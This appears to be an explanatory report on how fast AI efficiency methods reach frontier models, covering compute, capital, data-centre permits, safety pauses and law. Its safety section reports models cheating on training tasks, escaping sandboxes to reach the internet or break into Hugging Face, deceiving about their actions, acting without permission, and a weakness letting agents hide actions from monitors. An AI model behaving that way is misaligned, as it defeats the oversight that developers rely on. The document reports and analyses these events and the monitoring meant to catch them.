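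A short lag can also be misleading. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months, using an estimated one-eighth of the compute. If progress in methods over those three months explained the whole difference, methods would have been improving about 4,000-fold a year. It is much more likely that DeepSeek was already more efficient on these benchmarks, or that Anthropic had spent compute on skills the index doesn't measure.

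Some developers release both open and closed models. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but has kept its best ones closed. It may use a method in a closed model months before any of its open models benefit, and the open-weight lag would include this delay even though Alibaba already had the method.

### Can copying make up for a tenfold compute gap?

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho argues that copying methods can't make up for such a gap, mainly because copying helps both sides. If DeepSeek publishes a better form of attention, Anthropic can use it too. Even a follower that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the rival would keep improving its own models during that time.

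Copying could help a follower more if it replaced research. Suppose the leader spends three quarters of its compute on experiments and the rest on its final training run. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could copy the results and put all of its compute into its final run, which would be only 2.5 times smaller than the leader's. But MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. They may need experiments to make a copied method work, as Zhipu did when it adapted Muon to its own form of attention, or they may be trying to get ahead with their own ideas.

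Distillation favours the follower more clearly. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that it narrows a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it. Under the growth rates assumed above, the lag would be about six months if distillation cut a follower's compute needs by a factor of three, and about four and a half months if it cut them by a factor of four. Both are close to what Edwards and Emberson found. The agreement is only suggestive, because the growth rates were chosen for illustration and tuning to benchmarks would also shorten the measured lag.

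Distillation also depends on access to the leader's models. If a developer reserved its strongest model for its own staff or a few trusted customers, competitors would find it much harder to catch up this way, even if the developer's methods still leaked.

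## What do capital, hardware, electricity and permits hold back?

A shortage of chips or electricity limits how many training methods a developer can test, how large a run it can use them in, and how soon it benefits from methods that need new hardware. Such a shortage rarely stops a developer from adopting a better method, because most methods run on chips the developer already has.

The case for fast adoption is mostly about cost, since a better optimizer or data filter is just code. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that an AI data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. For a developer that uses one gigawatt entirely for training, a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 is worth another 0.2 gigawatts. That capacity would have cost nearly $9 billion, while the method takes some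 engineers' time and test runs.

Gains of this size seem to be common. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that every frontier company regularly finds small gains of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and occasionally very large ones of about 10x.

### Where physical capacity still matters

Developers need chips for experiments, for the larger runs that scale-dependent gains require, and for serving users. A few methods are worth using only on a new generation of chips.

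Serving customers can suddenly take chips away from research. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand, so paying customers hit usage limits and outages. AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Suppose a company uses 60,000 chips for serving and 40,000 for research. If demand rises by half and no new chips arrive, serving takes 90,000 chips and leaves 10,000 for research.

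Efficiency gains in serving free up chips for research. If the same company halves the compute each answer needs, it can meet the higher demand with 45,000 chips and has 55,000 left for research. Some companies expect much larger savings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Meta as telling investors that it expects to make its Muse AI, which is very compute-intensive to run, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

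A developer that runs short of chips can also rent them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. The leading developers could therefore add compute for a while by outbidding other users instead of waiting for new data centers.

### Number formats that need new chips

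Low-precision training is the clearest example of a method held back by hardware. Developers long used 16 bits for most of the numbers in a training run. An 8-bit format takes up half the memory, and chips designed for it can do about twice as many multiplications per second. This saves the developer chip-hours and electricity, but the number of operations (FLOP) stays the same.

NVIDIA's A100 chip, introduced in 2020, has no circuits for multiplying 8-bit floating-point numbers. Software can store numbers on it in that format, but has to convert them back to 16 bits before multiplying, so the arithmetic is no faster than with 16-bit numbers. The H100 generation added 8-bit circuits, and the Blackwell generation that followed added 4-bit ones.

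Fewer bits also mean coarser rounding. The usual 4-bit format has only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, plus their negatives. Rounded directly, 0.02, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 become 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. If the software first multiplies all four by 10, they round to 0, 1, 3 and 6, and dividing by 10 again gives 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. But if the group also contained 60, the software would have to multiply by 0.1 instead, and the four small numbers would all round to zero.

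DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scaling factor when it trained DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit arithmetic, and it kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. In its tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly in a 4-bit format, with results close to those of 8-bit training.

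8-bit arithmetic makes a whole training run less than twice as fast, because multiplications are only part of the work. If they take up 60% of each training step and 8-bit arithmetic halves their time, the step takes 70% as long and the run is 1.43 times as fast. A developer gains even less if only some of its chips support the format. If those chips do a fifth of its calculation, its total output rises by less than 9%.

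How quickly that share grows depends on deliveries. Google says its servers generally have useful lives of six years, so a company that only replaced old machines might need that long to switch completely. Leading developers add chips much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, OpenAI's stock of compute has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide more than half of its compute, so a new format could become useful across most of it within a year or two of the first deliveries.

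### DeepSeek-V3 and export controls

American export controls stop Chinese developers from buying the best AI chips. NVIDIA designed the H800 for China to comply with the 2022 rules, with slower links between chips than the H100. The US government banned sales of the H800 to China in 2023.

DeepSeek's training of V3 on H800s is the best-known case of methods making up for limited hardware. Josephson notes that the run took 2.788 million chip-hours, compared with 30.84 million H100 hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In an early 2025 essay, Epoch AI judged that V3 performed at least as well as Llama. Josephson credits three methods: a mixture-of-experts design, low-precision arithmetic, and a form of attention that compresses the keys and values the model stores.

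A rough calculation suggests that the mixture-of-experts design did the most to reduce chip-hours. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND approximation its pretraining took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, or 11.5 times as much. It also took 11.1 times as many chip-hours, so each chip did about the same amount of calculation per hour in both runs, even though DeepSeek used the faster 8-bit format. The format may have done little more than compensate for the slower links and the extra traffic between experts.

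The chip-hour comparison covers only the final runs, so it leaves out DeepSeek's experiments and failed attempts, its staff, and the cost of buying the chips. The two companies also used different training data, and DeepSeek improved V3 in post-training with outputs from one of its own reasoning models. Meta had chosen a simple design to keep training stable.

Epoch AI describes V3 as an example of the long trend in efficiency, which it puts at about threefold a year. At that rate an elevenfold saving would take more than two years, but V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1. Llama was probably well behind the most efficient methods of its time, so the comparison likely overstates DeepSeek's progress.

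Josephson expects export controls to slow Chinese developers but not stop them, because the controls make it harder to discover and test methods that need large scale but don't prevent developers from adopting methods that help at any size. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An elevenfold saving in compute would almost close this gap, but only if the larger site's owner did not adopt the same methods.

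### Why efficiency can raise spending on compute

After DeepSeek released V3 and R1, many commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox in response, in which people use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently.

Whether this happens depends on how strongly demand responds. If a new method halves the compute needed for a task, total compute rises by half if people then have AI do three times as many tasks, but falls by a quarter if they have it do only 50% more. Epoch AI points out that more efficient use of water has often raised total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just cut costs. Most studies of modern energy markets also find that the rebound in use is too small to cancel the savings.

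Epoch AI nevertheless expects efficiency gains to raise spending on AI compute, because the performance effect makes large training runs more worthwhile and because businesses use cheaper, better AI services in place of other things, such as human labour. V3's design changes should also help at very large scale, so they give the richest companies a reason to train larger models, whereas distillation gives them less reason because it mainly makes existing performance cheaper.

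As evidence, the essay cites the rise in spending on AI compute by more than three orders of magnitude while methods improved quickly. This shows that efficiency gains don't always reduce spending, but spending might have risen for other reasons. Such growth can also end, as it did with ordinary computers. The cost of calculation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, and American spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000. It then declined as a share of the economy, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. Epoch AI thinks that AI can avoid a similar decline if it becomes able to do much of the work that people do.

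So far, spending has risen as the essay predicted. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. Better methods have therefore not left developers with spare chips, and may even increase competition for new ones by making each chip more valuable.

### Is there enough capital?

The four largest American spenders invested about $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier by Fitzgerald's calculation. The table, in billions of dollars, uses his figures except for Microsoft's quarterly spending, which comes from Martin's *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*.

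| Company | Spent in third quarter | Forecast for the year, made in January | Forecast made in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | Over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 210 | Over 640 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its forecast may cover a different twelve months from the others. The totals include ordinary cloud services and, at Amazon, warehouses.

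These companies can no longer easily pay for this out of what they earn. According to Epoch AI figures in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, capital spending at the four and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while their cash from operations grew by 23%. By the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta were all spending more than their businesses brought in.

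Borrowing has filled the gap so far, even for much smaller companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the financing of a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion in loans to a separate company, which buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. They lent another $15.2 billion for five data centres. If Anthropic stops paying for the chips, Broadcom, which profits from their sale, will cover most of the lenders' losses. Google gives similar support for the rent on the data centres.

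Broadcom's promise makes borrowing cheaper. Lenders accepted 5.75% on most of the debt it covers, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it doesn't. Part of the difference is because the covered lenders are also repaid first. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute for the largest developers.

The Information reached the opposite conclusion, calling capital the main bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three companies that rent out AI chips. It cited one forecast under which nearly $7 trillion of investment would be needed by 2030. Both views may be right about different companies. Anthropic could borrow cheaply because two much larger companies shared the risk, and a developer without such partners might have to pay far more or be unable to borrow at all.

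Microsoft's experience also suggests that money is not the tightest limit for the richest companies. It spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, after telling investors to expect more than $50 billion, and cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* attributes the cut to outside providers that were late delivering the computing capacity Microsoft had ordered. Demand was not the problem, since revenue from Microsoft's cloud service Azure grew 48% in the same quarter.

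### From an empty site to a working data centre

To build a new data centre, a developer first has to find land with access to power, then get permits for construction, water and air pollution. Local rules vary so much that the process has no typical length. Some projects also need a full federal environmental review, which took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018.

Electricity often takes longest. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* cites an average wait of four years in the United States between first requesting a grid connection and receiving power, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. During that time, the utility studies the extra load, plans new transmission, buys equipment and builds the lines and substation. There are similar queues for connecting power plants. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical plant completed in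 2023 took nearly five years to go from connection request to operation, up from less than two years for plants completed in 2008.

Equipment is scarce too. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that buyers were waiting up to four years for a large power transformer, which converts electricity between voltages, and that typical waits had almost doubled since 2021. Manufacturers have reason to be cautious about expanding, because factories for transformers, turbines or switchgear take decades to pay for themselves. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, at usual margins a new factory is worth building only if demand from AI lasts 10 to 30 years.

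Many developers therefore generate their own electricity, at least at first. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that natural gas is popular because it is fairly cheap and available all day, and the plants can be built quickly. OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas relies on gas turbines but will probably draw more on the grid and the state's wind power later. Epoch AI estimates that a very large power plant takes two to three years to build.

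Building the shell of a data center takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets. Epoch AI allows another 150 days from the completion of the roof to the start of operation, to fit out the interior, install the racks of chips and connect the network. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, but the developer can do this during construction.

The steps overlap, so the slowest one sets the opening date. The table assumes that the developer starts everything at once, needs 21 months for the shell and five for fitting out, and has no trouble with permits or chips:

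| Source of power | Power ready after | Building ready after | Opening | Opening if builders finish six months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New grid connection | 48 months | 26 months | 48 months | 48 months |
| New gas plant on site | 30 months | 26 months | 30 months | 30 months |
| Connection already in place | 0 months | 26 months | 26 months | 20 months |

Faster construction helps only a site that already has power. For this reason, Epoch AI says a powered site is not interchangeable with empty land, and Anthropic's programme used several developers who already controlled powered sites.

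The largest sites have opened faster than average. Epoch AI's satellite images and permit records show them going from empty land to operation in under two years, and xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus site in 122 days. But sites can open well before they are complete. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site to reach full operation in September 2027, 18 months after its first phase started in March 2026.

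Chip production limits the whole industry and takes longer to expand. Expanding an existing factory takes about two years, including a wait of 12 to 18 months for the main equipment. Building a new factory for advanced chips takes four to five years. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan's TSMC made the equivalent of one to two million H100s in 2024, perhaps a tenth to a hundredth of what a single $300 billion investment in computing would require. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it.

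Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use. Investors would also want to see returns from one expansion before they paid for the next. A trillion-dollar cluster would have arrived around 2030 on the earlier trend, but with the longer delays it would arrive around 2035.

This slowdown is not visible yet at the largest sites. Since mid-2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for electrical power every ten. But sites opening now were decided on years ago, so a slowdown in new projects would take time to appear.

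### The Texas pause

Permits can also delay projects without warning. On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had audited every project in the queue. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users had asked the grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. Data centres accounted for about 90% of the requests.

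Many of these projects will probably never be built. By Epoch AI's cost estimate, building even half of the data-centre capacity would cost roughly ten times what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in 2026. But ERCOT can't tell in advance which projects are serious, and the serious ones wait behind the rest. ERCOT had just designed a process to study large requests in batches, but postponed the first batch because of the order.

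The order covered data centres of every size and type. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) identified two likely exemptions: about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, and sites that generate all their own power and stay off it. International Business Times UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* predicted that developers would respond by installing more gas generators on site. It also reported that New York had begun a year-long halt in July.

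Gas generators need air-pollution permits, so the second exemption became less useful on 21 September, when Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits for data centres. In October, campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The agency suspended them, then shut down its automated filing system and asked for applications on paper.

Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep the approvals on hold until legislators passed new laws. The environmental agency resumed its reviews later that month, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information about the effects on communities (La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). One of the first permits apparently went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre (Fox 7 Austin, *Texas data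 center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

The audit itself took longer. Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* that ERCOT had aimed from the start to finish by December. By early December, 95% of the projects had answered the audit's more than 250 questions, and KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) gave 10 December as the planned completion date. The pause therefore lasts at least four months. It may barely affect a project that expected to wait four years for power, but it delays one that was about to connect by the full length of the pause. Hinojosa takes office in January 2027, and her promised moratorium could extend the delay.

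None of this stopped developers from changing how they used chips that were already running in Texas.

### A year without new chips

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s and receives no new chips for a year. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, those H100s can perform about 10^27 FLOP that year. If the developer uses half of this for serving, 35% for experiments and 15% for its final training run, that run gets about 1.5×10^26 FLOP.

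| Improvement | What the developer can do during the year |
|---|---|
| Better optimizer or cleaner data | Use it in the next training run |
| New post-training method | Apply it to an existing model |
| More efficient serving | Use it at once and move the spare chips to research |
| 8-bit training | Use it, since H100s have the circuits |
| 4-bit training | Save memory, but wait for new chips to save time |
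| Gain that grows with scale | Get only the gain available at the size of run it can afford |
| Method that helps only above 10^27 FLOP | Wait |

If the developer gets no new chips but the methods it can use double its efficiency, the effective compute of its final run doubles. If its compute had also grown 2.2-fold, as OpenAI's has, effective compute would have grown 4.4-fold. It would have grown about 5.5-fold if the gain from one of those methods increased with scale as fast as the Transformer's. So in this example the developer still makes progress, but ends up with less than half the effective compute it would have had with new chips.

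The developer can offset the loss for a while by raising the final run's share of its compute from 15% to 33%, which lets it train as large a model as it would have with 2.2 times as many chips. Epoch AI expects developers to do something like this, and thinks it could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in their total compute slows. In this example, the extra 18 percentage points come from experiments, whose compute falls by half, so the developer will have fewer tested methods ready for the following run. Doing the same again in the second year would take 73% of its compute, so it would have to take chips away from its users.

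## How far do safety checks and legal duties delay adoption?

A method that saves compute can still produce a model that its developer considers unsafe to train further or release. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their training for safety reasons, usually for between eleven days and several weeks. Most of these stops delayed particular training runs, and much of the research on new methods continued during them.

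### What each check can stop

A safety check covers how the resulting model behaves, how people could misuse it and whether the developer can contain it. Tests for compute savings don't measure these things, so a method can pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, a reinforcement learning method may raise scores quickly because the model has learned to cheat on its training tasks.

| Step | What the developer checks | What a failure stops |
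|---|---|---|
| Tests at rising sizes | Whether the method saves compute | The method |
| During reinforcement learning | Whether the model cheats or tries to escape its test environment | The run, and sometimes the tasks or rewards behind the problem |
| Before internal use | Whether staff can safely let the model act on company systems | Use by the developer's own staff |
| Before release | Whether the model and its safeguards withstand misuse | The release |

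OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which a model needs one safety review before it moves from sealed research environments to internal use and another before public release. A failure at the internal stage can also slow research, because OpenAI's researchers use its models to run experiments.

The more dangerous a model might be, the earlier the checks apply. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. GPT-6 Astra became the first model at that level in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.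 Safety checks at OpenAI can therefore now delay training as well as releases.

### The delays of 2026

The table lists the main delays, most of which the two companies described in their own posts:

| When | Developer | What it stopped | Length | What had to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Reinforcement learning of Mythos Preview | Three days of training discarded | A run |
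| April | Anthropic | Changes to reinforcement learning tasks | About a month | New tasks and rewards |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning of models intended for release | Two weeks | Runs |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More than two weeks | A run |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks, longer for some | Parts of runs |
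| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Runs and some experiments |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | A release |
| Reported in November | Anthropic | Pretraining of new frontier models | Six weeks | Runs |

Anthropic's April freeze is the clearest case of a check delaying the improvements themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company was producing new training environments, which combine tasks with software that scores the model's attempts, faster than it could vet them. Some rewarded cheating and others were impossible to solve. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and reinstated them only after fixing them. A team with better tasks had to wait to use them, even if they would have saved a lot of compute.

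The summer pauses followed an incident in July in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided workload by workload what could resume. Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments after finding that its models had gained access to real computer systems during outside tests.

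Research on methods seems to have continued. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in mid-August, while its largest run was still on hold. But this average could rise even if the most demanding tests stopped. On 18 August, OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of workloads to more secure systems, and on 1 September it was still holding back some small experimental runs.

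Moving staff to security work can also slow research, though such changes would not appear in a list of paused runs. From April, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects.

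OpenAI's September pause was shorter but broader. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training used a network configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It had also stopped using its frontier models internally, so the pause probably interrupted some tests of new methods.

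OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, says the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so any efficiency gains from pretraining can still reach users in a later model. If the reinforcement learning method caused the problems, OpenAI may have to change or abandon that method.

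InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed its pretraining runs by six weeks, a decision the company says it made independently of any security incident. This delays the use of any new architecture or optimizer that was ready for those runs. But it also gives researchers six more weeks to test other methods, so a method that would have narrowly missed the runs may now be included.

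### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to older safety-critical industries and defines it in terms of the decision to deploy a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers the decision to develop a system, including training it.

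On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the safety steps a developer would have to take. Staff and AI agents would review the training tasks, and the scoring software would penalise cheating. The developer would measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate that would block further progress. Security teams would use partly trained copies of the model to attack its sandbox, the sealed environment it runs in. A live monitor would pause the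 run if it detected dangerous behaviour. According to thezvi, the guidelines also call for people to set out in advance how the run could go wrong, and for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

A developer can reuse much of this work, such as the sandbox and the monitoring software. But it has to review new tasks each time, and it can't test the sandbox against a partly trained model until that model exists. A method that needs many new tasks may therefore take longer to approve than a new optimizer used with the old tasks.

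A safety check delays adoption more if the next training run also has to wait for it. In the earlier example, with a large run every six months, a method took an average of seven months to reach users after passing its tests. If a safety case adds a month to post-training, the average becomes eight months. If it also pushes back later runs, so that they start every seven months, the average becomes eight and a half.

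Safety checks also use compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the model use it monitors. If generating attempts at tasks takes 60% of a reinforcement learning run's compute, monitoring them adds 12% to the run's compute. A method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 would normally save 17%, but a monitored run with the new method would use only 7% less compute than an unmonitored run with the old one. The developer still has the same reason to adopt the method, since it would have to monitor runs with the old one too.

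### Efficient methods that hide a model's reasoning

Researchers call a reasoning model's written steps its chain of thought. Developers read it, usually with the help of other models, to catch plans to cheat or escape. Some more efficient training methods could make the chain of thought less useful for this.

One such method would be to reward good reasoning directly. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts. If the scoring software checks only the answers, 99 attempts earn nothing. If it also scored the reasoning, it could reward the attempts that started well, and the model might need fewer attempts to learn. But the model might also learn to write reasoning that scores well while it does something else.

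In its September guidelines, OpenAI says automated scoring software should not have access to the chain of thought. Anthropic also tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, because it fears a model would learn to hide its real reasoning. In the spring, Anthropic found that some of its runs had accidentally trained on it, and added technical protections. Both companies are giving up a possible source of efficiency to help them monitor their models.

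A model could also save compute by writing out less reasoning, for example 2,000 tokens where an older model needed 10,000, but a monitor may then have less to read. Brockman has warned that monitoring could become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it out. The shorter record may still be as useful to a monitor if the model has only stopped repeating itself.

OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability (how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour) during training and before deployment. A method that saves compute could still fail this evaluation, and a developer might then use it only in weaker models, which pose less risk. Outsiders would rarely learn of such a decision, because developers have little reason to announce the methods they reject.

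### What the law requires

The laws that now cover frontier developers mostly require them to assess risks, publish documents and report incidents. The European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act don't require developers to get government approval before starting a training run.

Some of the EU rules apply during training. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass that level, though the notice itself doesn't stop the training run. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

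The threshold is based on actual compute, not effective compute. A method that halves the compute needed for the same performance would bring a model from 1.5×10^25 FLOP down to 7.5×10^24, below the threshold. The rule could encourage a smaller developer to adopt such a method. However, the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, and the largest developers train so far above it that halving their compute would not bring them under it.

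Other duties begin at release. In California, a large developer has to publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an old one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the EU and Californian rules, mainly covers models it has already released. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company considers whether to update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months under the EU rules. It also has to revise a report if post-training changes what the model can do. A new post-training method could therefore create more paperwork than a faster way of pretraining the same model.

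The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

Outside reviews have so far been mostly voluntary. In October 2026, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. If the law required repairs to be verified before training resumed, verification could take longer than the review itself.

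Courts could intervene more abruptly. In September, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards. Such an order could stop a training run until the approval came.

### Weeks, or the longest step?

The record of 2026 mostly supports the view that safety checks delay releases by weeks. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days, and it released GPT-6 Astra between them. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* says that neither company stopped all its work, and suggests that clearing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for release probably took the last few weeks before its launch. Testing has taken much longer in the past. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months after training it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*. If post-training and checks took six months in the schedule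 above, they would be the longest step, and a method would take 11 months on average to reach users.

OpenAI's leaders expect safety to limit AI development more than it does now. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that monitorability and alignment will limit progress in the immediate term. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), argues that a developer should take "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard and that no fixed delay can guarantee this.

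The reason for a delay probably matters more than the average length of past delays. Engineers can patch a faulty sandbox within days or weeks, as OpenAI did in September. Nobody knows how long it takes to correct a model that deceives its users, and a developer may give up on the release instead, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. Competition pushes developers to shorten delays. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and Anthropic's current safety policy leaves room for judgement. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the goals in the company's safety roadmap are not hard commitments.

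On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed common standards to reduce this pressure. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before going past successive capability thresholds, and the first decision would depend mainly on monitorability. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it falls as the loss falls. Under this rule, a better optimizer would let a developer reach a threshold with less compute, but the developer would still have to show that its safeguards were good enough to cross it. Improvements in reasoning might partly escape the limit because perplexity doesn't capture them, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts.

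## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to spread, and why?

The delays described so far last weeks, months or at most a few years, but steam, electricity and computers took decades to change the economy after people could first buy them. Steam engines added little to British growth until about 80 years after James Watt's improved engine, because engineers needed most of that time to make the engine good enough. Electricity took about 40 years to transform American factories. With electricity and computers, much of the delay came from users, who had to replace old equipment and reorganise their work.

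### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, is the best-known account of slow electrification. It dates the first central power stations, in New York and London, to 1881. In 1899, electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Motors took about two more decades to reach half of that capacity.

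The reasons lie in how factories distributed power, which Devine (1983) traced in *From Shafts to Wires* through the engineering journals of the time. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried power from the shaft to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to it. The shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if it broke, every machine in the room stopped. Friction in the shafts and belts used up between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

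At first, owners replaced only the engine. In one Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single electric motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now use power from a dam some distance upriver, but nothing on the factory floor had changed. Some older factories kept this arrangement until the 1960s.

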